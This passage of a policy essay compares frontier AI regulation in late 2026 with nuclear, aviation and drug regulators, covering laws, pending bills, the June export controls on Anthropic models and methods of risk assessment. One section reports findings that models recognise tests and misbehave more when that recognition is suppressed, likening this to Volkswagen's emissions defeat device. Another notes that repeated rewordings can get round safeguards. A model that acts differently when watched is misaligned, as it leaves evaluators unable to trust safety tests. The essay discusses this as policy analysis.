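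Governments can now easily identify the leading developers, which makes that condition look like less of a problem than it did in 2024. The lack of good tests still looks like a strong reason not to copy the FDA's whole system. Carpenter and Ezell suggest learning from lighter rules first, without ruling out approval, and point out that American drug regulation did the same. From 1906 the government could inspect most medicines and remove them from sale, but it did not review them in advance until the 1930s. They admit that this gradual approach has a serious flaw when the first disaster could be hard to recover from.

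### The law in December 2026

The European Union relies on notification and continuing duties. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 computing operations in training. It must then test the model for severe risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but companies do not need its approval before releasing a model.

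California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report when they release a new frontier model, and to tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have had to register with the state since November. Neither law makes a developer wait for approval. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists it among the laws that a pending federal bill would replace.

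China comes closest to product approval. Since August 2023, companies have had to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if they offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. Legally this is a filing, but in practice companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch. Under the national standard for the assessment, a service must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse. Many of the risks listed in the standard concern political content, and the rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally. Something like licensing can therefore still leave out several of the hazards that worry people most about frontier AI.

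The US federal government has a voluntary scheme, which President Trump created on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design a framework under which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The examination would focus on cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

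The order's section on frontier models does not authorise a licensing requirement, but a later section leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the order does not stop an agency from imposing one under another law. The Standard (2026) goes beyond this wording when it describes the order as ruling out mandatory licensing. The voluntary accord that six companies signed in September does not require them to seek permission.

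### Bills in Congress

The most developed federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require licences for outside auditors but not for frontier developers. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. Developers would have to disclose details of their models, plan for severe risks and report safety incidents to the government, and the auditors would check their work, as Saxena reports. The government could revoke an auditor's licence, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of review.

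The bill does allow the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

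Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her new version would override state laws only where they were less strict, and would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

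The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Until the department was fully staffed and had made safety rules, nobody could train or modify a system that had used at least 10^25 operations, or deploy one that was not already released. In the EU, a developer that crosses almost the same threshold has to notify the Commission rather than stop. Under the bill, people who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

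Both bills were still in committee at the last report and will expire if they do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will have only 56 of the 60 senators normally needed to end debate on a bill, and President Trump could veto any bill they pass.

### The June restrictions

Ten days after signing the executive order, the Trump administration used an older law to impose a licensing requirement that the order had not authorised. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered even Anthropic's own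 foreign employees. Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching off both models for every customer.

Lutnick's stated reason for the export controls was that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause seems to have been a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites Politico's account that officials thought findings from Amazon proved a threat to national security. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business'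 *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), describing the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Before the release, the US government, UK AISI and others had helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

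The Commerce Department had imposed the controls through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. The department often sends such letters to stop sales of chips or chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in every country.

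According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal grounds: a power to place temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that foreign military intelligence might obtain. In its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the Office of Rep. Liccardo asked whether the department had first consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the law on emerging technologies requires. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce under secretary, told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that none was necessary.

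While those controls were still in place, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model (TechSpot, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, 2026). OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary and, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), said this kind of arrangement should not become the "long-term default".

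The same day, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June and wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic had added filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks, which also sent some routine coding requests to an older model. It also promised the government access to future models before release. The White House then cleared GPT-5.6, and OpenAI planned a general release on 9 July, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

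The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and OpenAI's limited release was due to last 13. Both were much shorter than the FDA's ten-month review, though Anthropic had to withdraw a model its customers were already using.

### Permission without criteria

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, called the result de facto licensing, meaning that developers wait for the government's consent even though no law requires them to. In *What Should Be Done*, a Hyperdimensional post with a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views, Ball argued that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get permission, including the officials who gave it. He expected the officials to refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard. He also doubted that they could write a good one soon, because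 the administration had few people with experience of frontier AI.

Ball thought the delays would be costly because a developer earns back much of the cost of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up. He also argued that safeguards improve when many people use them and the developer sees what goes wrong. If only a few approved organisations can use the best models, he added, those organisations will probably be ones that are already powerful. Still, he called the administration's security concerns legitimate and said he had raised them himself while working in the White House.

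Ball was too pessimistic about refusals, since officials cleared Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within about two weeks of OpenAI's limited release. His complaint about criteria holds up better. Fox Business could not establish which changes or promises had persuaded officials to lift the controls on Anthropic, so other developers could not have learned from the case what they would need to do. A drug company that fails to win approval gets a letter from the FDA listing the problems, and it can appeal. Critics described by Roytburg and Nolan warned that without published criteria or appeals, the government could favour some companies over others. Just Security noted speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had already designated a supply chain risk.

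The term "de facto licensing" fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's, because OpenAI agreed to a request while Anthropic faced a formal licence requirement backed by penalties. That requirement covered only access by foreigners, but it had the same effect as a licence requirement for release because Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone.

In both cases the government had a veto but had not said which tests a model must pass, so neither was approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it. CAISI could test models but not stop their release. According to Ball, its staff were reportedly under orders to stop work for much of this period. A larger budget for CAISI would not have made the veto depend on its test results.

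### Is the missing regime a fair objection?

If the lack of licensing disqualified the comparison, nobody could ever cite a regulator that issues licenses as evidence that an unlicensed industry needs more oversight.

An industry's lack of licensing does not rule out comparing it with licensed industries, as dietary supplements show. Under a 1994 law, an American company can sell most supplements without proving to the FDA that they are safe. Ephedra, a herbal stimulant, became popular for weight loss. The FDA proposed limits on it in 1997 but did not ban it until 2004, after reports linking it to more than a hundred deaths. Someone who thinks the FDA had too little power over ephedra would naturally compare it with the agency's power over medicines. Replying that supplements do not need approval would not answer this person, because that is what they are complaining about.

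The absence of licensing does not prove that regulation falls short either. Shops sell kitchen knives without government approval, and few people want that to change. Advocates of licensing frontier AI need to show that its dangers are severe enough to warrant it, and that requiring permission would prevent enough of them to outweigh the drawbacks. Comparison with mature regulators can show that the United States does not license frontier AI as it does other serious hazards, but the case for doing so has to rest on evidence about AI.

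The absence of licensing weakens comparisons of headcount more, because many employees of the older regulators process applications, and an agency that receives none does not need them. The FDA's budget gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Companies' fees, which mainly support the review of applications, cover $1.81 billion of the $2.50 billion the FDA spends on human drugs. Without the fees, the programme would still have about $690 million, or 46 times CAISI's 2026 budget, down from 167 times. The calculation is crude because the fees also fund some safety monitoring and public money helps pay for reviews. But it suggests that licensing work could explain much of the gap, though not all of it.

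Subtracting the licensing staff could also make CAISI's task look easier than it is. The FDA can make a drug company pay for trials and hand over the results, whereas CAISI has to design and run its own tests and depends on developers for access. Without licensing, an AI office has fewer applications to read but more evidence to gather itself. A fairer comparison would compare staff who do similar work, such as CAISI's testers and the NRC's researchers.

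The most forceful American intervention in AI so far came in June, without a new law. Officials imposed it in a day and withdrew it in less than three weeks. Forecasts therefore need to allow for controls that can appear long before a mature regulator does and can be withdrawn quickly.

Congress also has options between a full FDA-style system and nothing. It could make the executive order's 30-day examination compulsory and let officials extend it if a model showed specified dangerous abilities. A developer would not have to prove that its model was safe for every use, which Carpenter and Ezell's analysis suggests nobody could yet do. Congress would still have to specify what evidence justified an extension and who could hear an appeal. Without those rules, a developer in Anthropic's position would have the same argument with the government before the release instead of after it.

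## Uncertain routes to harm

If Congress let officials delay a dangerous model, it would have to decide how much danger justifies a delay. The regulators of reactors, aircraft and medicines each have measures of danger that their industry accepts. Frontier AI has none, partly because nobody knows every chain of events by which a model could lead to injury or loss. An AI office may still be able to learn from nuclear regulators, who also began without accident data and took about two decades to produce a risk estimate that was more than a guess.

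### How older regulators measure danger

Nuclear engineers estimate a reactor's core damage frequency, which is how often they expect its fuel to overheat badly enough to be damaged. The NRC's benchmark is about once in 10,000 years for each reactor. The measure is useful because, according to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a reactor could release very large amounts of radioactivity only if its fuel melted. By identifying every way the fuel could melt, engineers can therefore account for nearly every way a reactor could cause a disaster.

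Aviation regulators limit failures per flight hour. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the limit for a critical function such as flight control as one failure in a billion hours. Nobody can confirm that rate by flying, because an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year would need more than 300,000 years to reach a billion. Engineers therefore calculate it from the failure rates of the parts.

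Drug regulators look at what happens to patients. A trial's clinical endpoint might be a death or a stroke, and researchers compare how often it occurs with and without the drug. Some trials use a quicker substitute, such as blood pressure, which can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because they assumed this would prevent sudden deaths. When researchers later counted deaths in a trial, more than twice as many patients had died on the drugs as on a placebo.

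### Multiplying probabilities

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of an accident by combining the failure probabilities of a system's parts. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, reduces it to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Engineers often set out the answers in an event tree, which starts with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail.

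Suppose a reactor's cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Either of two emergency pumps can keep the fuel cool, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 attempts (1/100 × 1/100). The fuel then melts once in 10 million years (1/1,000 × 1/10,000). If the containment building fails in one melt out of ten, radioactivity escapes once in 100 million years.

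Now suppose that one mechanic maintains both pumps, and that in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, a mistake by the mechanic has disabled both. The chance of losing both rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000.

| Outcome | Pumps fail independently | A shared mistake can disable both |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel melts | Once in 10 million years | About once in 910,000 years |
| Fuel melts and radioactivity escapes | Once in 100 million years | About once in 9.1 million years |

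A third pump would make a meltdown 100 times less likely if the pumps failed independently, but it would hardly help if one mechanic's mistake could disable all three.

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by the NRC's historian (Wellock 2021), describes a dispute of this kind. Around 1969, experts began to worry that a reactor's emergency shutdown system might fail when needed. The reactor maker General Electric (GE) put the chance at less than one in 400 trillion. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, put it at about one in 1,000. Shared causes of failure probably explain much of the gap, since a single manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

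Even a mature method of assessing risk depends on its assumptions. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) objected that nuclear risk studies assumed plants always met safety requirements, although plants reported more than a thousand violations a year.

### What breaks for frontier AI

An event tree for a biological attack might begin with someone who wants to make a pathogen and asks a model for help. In the branch that leads to harm, the model's safeguards fail, its advice is correct, and the person obtains the materials, does the laboratory work and releases the pathogen. A developer can test the safeguards and the advice. The later steps depend on suppliers, police and the attacker's skill, which the developer can't observe.

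The steps are not independent either. Suppose one would-be attacker in 100 can get past the safeguards, and one in 100 can do the laboratory work. If the same skilled people can do both, the combined figure is still one in 100, whereas multiplying the two would give one in 10,000.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that outsiders cause if the operator's security was inadequate. Such a rule can make a company responsible for a long chain of events even if nobody knows how likely the chain is. If the rule were applied to AI, a court would still have to work out what the model contributed to the harm.

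Failure rates are hard to define for a system that determined people are trying to defeat. If a safeguard blocks 99.9 percent of dangerous requests, someone who asks once has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through. Someone who tries 1,000 different wordings has about a 63 percent chance, even if they learn nothing from the failures, and can then share the successful wording with others. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes in syntax made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time.

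The NRC specifies the attackers a plant must repel, including their numbers and weapons, and sends a mock attack force to each plant at least every three years. It does this without calculating the probability of sabotage the way it calculates the probability of a broken pipe. So a mature regulator can manage a danger from adaptive people without assigning it a frequency. An AI office could set a similar standard, such as resisting a skilled team for a fixed number of hours, though it would have to keep revising the standard as attackers improved.

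Reactor designers have a fairly settled list of events that can start an accident, including broken pipes and losses of power. Similar lists for AI usually include misuse, theft of the model and a model that acts against its developer's wishes, but nobody can show that these lists are complete.

Unlike industrial equipment such as pumps, some models can also recognise when they are being tested. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which made testing before release less reliable. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety document it published with the model in September 2025, gives some evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. The model said it suspected a test in about 13 percent of the conversations in an automated audit. When researchers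 suppressed internal patterns linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some cases. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports that an outside group, Apollo Research, declined to give a formal assessment. The model had said so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not expect to learn much without a lot more work.

Car regulators faced a cruder version of this problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers helped expose the fraud by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI testers can also study real use, but they can't wait for a real attack to find out whether a model will help with one.

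### Nuclear power before the data

In 1955 McCullough, Mills and Teller wrote in *The safety of Nuclear Reactors* that there had been "essentially no reactor accidents leading to serious consequences". Engineers therefore had no accident statistics to work from. GE had already tried to calculate the risk at the reactors it ran for the government at Hanford, in Washington state. In 1953 its head of statistics there proposed breaking a disaster into a chain of small malfunctions and combining their probabilities. GE gave up on realistic estimates eight months later. According to Bartel, it had struggled to imagine all the paths to failure, and its statisticians and reactor engineers did not know each other's fields.

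Without probabilities, the AEC's safety advisers relied on distance. Their formula set the radius of the empty zone around a reactor, in miles, at 0.01 times the square root of its power in kilowatts, so a 250,000-kilowatt reactor needed a five-mile radius. The advisers admitted they were being cautious because they knew so little.

Before passing a law on nuclear insurance, Congress wanted to know how bad an accident could be. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responded with WASH-740, a 1957 study by Brookhaven National Laboratory. WASH-740 calculated the damage if a large reactor lost its coolant and the emergency cooling and containment both failed. The AEC polled experts on the probability of such an accident. Some refused to give a number because they thought any number would suggest that the probability could be known.

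When Brookhaven updated the study in 1965, the worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths, mainly because reactors had grown. The AEC looked for a reassuring probability to present with it. One estimate, based on limited operating data, put the chance of a major accident at no more than one in 500 per year of operation. Another put it between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion a year. Staff judged the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

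WASH-1400, the *Reactor Safety Study*, was the first full attempt to calculate the probability of a serious reactor accident. The AEC commissioned it in 1972, and the NRC published the final version in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, led a team of about 60 people. They combined event trees with fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a system's failure back to the parts that could cause it. They took failure rates from operating experience and used judgement where data were lacking.

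| | WASH-740 (1957) | WASH-1400 (1975) |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Assumed a worst-case accident and polled experts on its probability | Combined the failure rates of parts and people in event trees and fault trees |
| Worst case | 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage | 3,300 prompt deaths, 45,000 fatal cancers over 50 years and $14 billion in property damage |
| Probability | About one in a million per reactor per year for a major accident | One in 17,000 per reactor per year for a core melt, in the 1974 draft |
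| Main criticism | Extreme assumptions, and a probability with no data behind it | Understated uncertainty, and a misleading summary |

The worst-case figures for WASH-1400 come from *Rasmussen and the CANDU Reactor*, by Edwards, a critic of nuclear power. The two studies give almost the same number of prompt deaths, so the main advance was in the probabilities. AEC leaders had hoped Rasmussen would confirm the old figure of one in a million. For 100 reactors, a yearly chance of one in a million per reactor would mean an accident every 10,000 years. A chance of one in 17,000 would mean a core melt about every 170 years, though most melts would not cause the worst case.

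The study also changed which accidents engineers worried about. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause contributed more to the risk. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with a small loss of coolant that operators misread.

Critics attacked the study's numbers and presentation. Its summary put an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion a year, against one in 4,000 for road accidents, as if the two figures were equally reliable. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error, partly because it could not properly quantify failures with shared causes. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he had no reason to think that the study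 had overestimated or underestimated the risk. The NRC accepted the group's findings in a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. The NRC no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable, but it supported wider use of the method, especially for comparing designs or accidents.

People still disagreed about whether the study had overstated or understated the risk. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compared the Lewis findings with those of the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the study had most likely overstated the risk, and that any understatement was by a factor of less than four. The operating record suggests that the study understated it. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and five large ones had melted down, or about one in every 2,900 reactor-years. That rate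 is six times the draft's estimate, though the count includes reactor types that the study did not cover. Three of the five meltdowns were at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled the safety systems of several reactors.

The NRC's confidence in very low risk estimates did not grow much either. In a 1990 study of five plants, it advised caution about any estimated core damage frequency below one in 100,000 a year. It also listed failures that engineers had recognised less well in 1975, such as failed seals on coolant pumps. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, nevertheless said decades later that Rasmussen's team had missed no important accident sequence.

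AI therefore shares its lack of accident data with early nuclear power. But nuclear engineers could measure how often pumps and valves failed without waiting for a meltdown. Their designs were also fairly stable, and physics limited how they could fail, as the blogger aashishreddy argues. AI researchers can measure how often a safeguard fails in tests, but that rate may not hold for the next model or the next attacker.

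### Attempts to measure AI risk

Quantitative risk models come closest to what Rasmussen did. In late 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, divided cyberattacks into steps and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attacked, their chance of success and the damage. It based these estimates on AI models' scores on hacking tests and the judgement of experts, some of them simulated by language models. SaferAI then combined the estimates in a computer simulation and found that AI made attacks faster and more effective and let them reach more targets.

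The main objection is that the crucial numbers still come from expert judgement, as they did in WASH-740. This is less of a problem for cyberattacks than for engineered pandemics. Cyberattacks happen every day, so researchers can eventually compare the estimates with real attacks, as long as victims report them and investigators can tell whether AI helped.

Risk thresholds leave out most of the calculation. Özcan finds in *Establishing AI risk thresholds* that government agencies in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines commonly set an acceptable level of risk that companies must show they meet. AI developers mostly write their own thresholds, based on what a model can do. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires stronger safeguards if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological weapon. The company decides on safeguards using test results and its own judgement.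 Özcan objects that the conditions and responses are loosely defined, and that no outside body has to check them continuously.

A capability threshold is also a substitute endpoint, like the irregular heartbeats in the drug trials. A model might pass a test of laboratory knowledge and still give little practical help, or fail it and help in a way the test did not cover. Developers can allow for this by acting before they are sure. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. The AEC's advisers had reasoned similarly when they demanded five empty miles around a reactor.

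Levy and Perl propose statistical certification, which would give regulators a failure rate. A public authority would set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which the system must work. Testers would then make many small random changes to sample inputs and record how close the system came to a wrong answer. They would use the spread of those results to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, without needing to see inside the system. On small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the method's estimates came within 1 percent of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

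That result is impressive for a narrow system, but those networks have about 300 artificial neurons, and what counts as a wrong answer is clear. The method also assumes that the results follow a bell curve, after a mathematical adjustment if necessary, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that this does not always hold. The biggest limitation for frontier AI is that the changes are random. The certificate therefore covers accidental errors but not deliberate attacks, and would not show how often a determined person could get help with a weapon.

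A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulators formally introduced the idea in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and UK AISI has drafted templates. One template sets out an argument, based on tests of a model's abilities, that the model is too weak to carry out certain cyberattacks. A reviewer can challenge the resulting document step by step.

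The flexibility helps when nobody can calculate a probability, but it also lets a company choose its own argument. Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases begin too late. Engineers consider a jet engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests are one part of the evidence. An AI safety case, by contrast, often relies on the developer not having found a problem just before release. They warn of "paper safety", in which the document only confirms a decision the company has already made. A case that relies on a model's weakness will also become invalid as models improve.

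### Inspectors and researchers

Many staff at the older regulators check companies against a known account of what could go wrong. If no such account exists for AI, hundreds of inspectors would have much less to check, and hiring more would not by itself solve this. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance and concludes that the top two are not yet feasible, including the one at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The NRC's inspection workforce is therefore a poor benchmark for an AI office, at least for hazards that nobody can yet measure.

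Some inspection is still worthwhile without a known failure rate. An inspector can check whether a developer guards its models, ran the tests it described and reported its incidents. But compliance can hide a danger that no one has measured. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan before the Fukushima accident, where formal procedures encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts.

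The case for more researchers seems stronger. An AI office has to help invent its methods, whereas a mature regulator inherits methods that earlier staff spent decades developing. The office also needs its own researchers because a company has reasons to prefer a low estimate of risk. The AEC could reject GE's estimate of one in 400 trillion only because it had staff who understood the calculation, and its advisers urged it to build more of that expertise.

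WASH-1400 gives a rough idea of the cost. It took three years, 70 person-years of work and about $4 million, or roughly $25 million in 2026 money. Spread over three years, that is more than half of CAISI's 2026 budget each year. The study covered one kind of accident at two reactors, and the NRC partly disowned its numbers four years later. An AI office would have to study several hazards at once and repeat much of the work when the models changed.

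Spending more does not guarantee an answer. In 1964, 11 years after its first attempt, GE still had no working model of reactor accidents. Meanwhile, regulators licensed reactors without knowing the probability of a meltdown, but required containment buildings, backup systems and distance from towns. An AI office could likewise require safeguards while its researchers worked out how to measure the risks. It would need fewer inspectors than the NRC to do this, but probably more researchers per hazard than an agency whose methods already work.

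## Regulators that matured over decades and after accidents

Nuclear regulators took decades to develop their current methods and powers. The FDA and the FAA also matured slowly, and gained some of their most important powers after people died. Critics of the comparison with frontier AI conclude that it is unfair to measure CAISI, which is about three years old, against agencies that have had decades to grow. They also conclude that strong oversight of AI will have to wait for an accident. Whether it must wait depends on how accidents affected regulation in the three older industries.

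### Medicines

Members of Congress introduced nearly 100 bills to regulate food and drugs between 1879 and 1906, when President Theodore Roosevelt signed the first broad federal law on both. According to the FDA's *Part I*, Upton Sinclair's novel about the meat-packing industry, *The Jungle*, finally pushed Congress to act. The law mainly regulated labels. A company had to list dangerous ingredients such as heroin and cocaine, but it could sell a drug without testing it. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover false claims about what a drug could cure.

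In the 1930s, FDA officials campaigned for a stronger law by displaying harmful products that companies could legally sell, including an eyelash dye that blinded a woman and a tonic containing radium. According to the FDA's *Part II*, the bill to replace the 1906 law then stalled in Congress for five years.

In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began shipping Elixir Sulfanilamide, a raspberry-flavoured liquid form of a drug for streptococcal infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Massengill checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats.

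*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to trace the bottles. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to seize it.

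President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, eight months after the first reports of deaths. Companies then had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, but they could start selling it if the agency did not object within 60 days.

Congress removed that default in 1962, after the thalidomide scandal. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959, but he was mainly concerned with high prices and misleading advertising. His bill changed after Americans learned of the birth defects thalidomide had caused abroad. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* explains that the agency's staff drafted new provisions to prevent a similar disaster. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously that October. It required companies to prove that a drug worked, not only that it was safe, and to wait for the FDA's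 approval.

According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, about 20,000 American patients took thalidomide in an unregulated trial even though the FDA had held up its approval, and the FDA linked 17 births of deformed infants to the drug.

### Aviation

The first scheduled passenger airline in the United States began flying across Tampa Bay in 1914. Fatal crashes were still routine in the 1920s, and according to the FAA, the industry's leaders asked for federal regulation because they thought aviation could not reach its commercial potential without it. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots and certifying aircraft, and also for fostering air commerce.

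A plane crash in 1931 killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach, and seven others. Another in 1935 killed Senator Bronson Cutting and four others. Congress responded in 1938 by creating an independent Civil Aeronautics Authority with its own board to investigate accidents. Two years later President Roosevelt split the authority in two and returned safety enforcement to the Department of Commerce.

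On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. The pilots were flying under visual rules, so they had to spot and avoid other aircraft themselves. American air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War, but the government had done little to reduce the risk of such collisions.

It took Congress another 26 months to pass the Federal Aviation Act, which set up the FAA. The FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* notes two more collisions in the spring of 1958, both between civil and military aircraft. Senator Mike Monroney introduced his bill on 21 May, the day after the second of these, and President Eisenhower signed it on 23 August. The FAA's *Chapter 2* cites another reason for the law, the coming arrival of jet airliners, which would be much faster than the aircraft that controllers were used to.

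### Nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology. A 1954 Act let private companies build reactors and required the Atomic Energy Commission to regulate their safety. Congress passed it three years before the first commercially licensed reactor supplied significant power to the grid.

*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed nuclear plants. To get a construction permit, a company had to give "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe. It could leave some safety questions open until it applied for an operating licence. The AEC judged each application separately because engineers still knew little about how metals and other materials behaved inside a reactor.

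The 1954 Act also told the AEC to promote nuclear power, and officials feared losing a "nuclear power race" to the Soviet Union. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby worried that the industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". A year later a group of utilities applied to build Fermi 1, an experimental type of reactor, on Lake Erie in Michigan. The AEC's safety advisers had reservations, but the AEC granted a conditional permit and withheld their report from Congress's atomic energy committee and the governor of Michigan, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025). In 1966 part of Fermi 1's fuel melted.

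By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that one agency should not both promote and regulate it. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened on 19 January 1975. No particular accident had prompted the change. On 28 March 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, though without a major release of radiation. According to the NRC's *History*, the agency's new priorities after the accident included operator training, emergency planning and severe accidents that begin with a small equipment failure.

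### How long it took

In the last column of this table, the count starts in 1914 for aviation and 1957 for nuclear power. People have sold medicines for centuries, so the count for medicines starts in 1879, when Congress began to consider bills on food and drugs.

| Change in regulation | Accident before it | Harm | Delay | Years after the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and Drugs Act, 1906 | No single accident | | | 27 |
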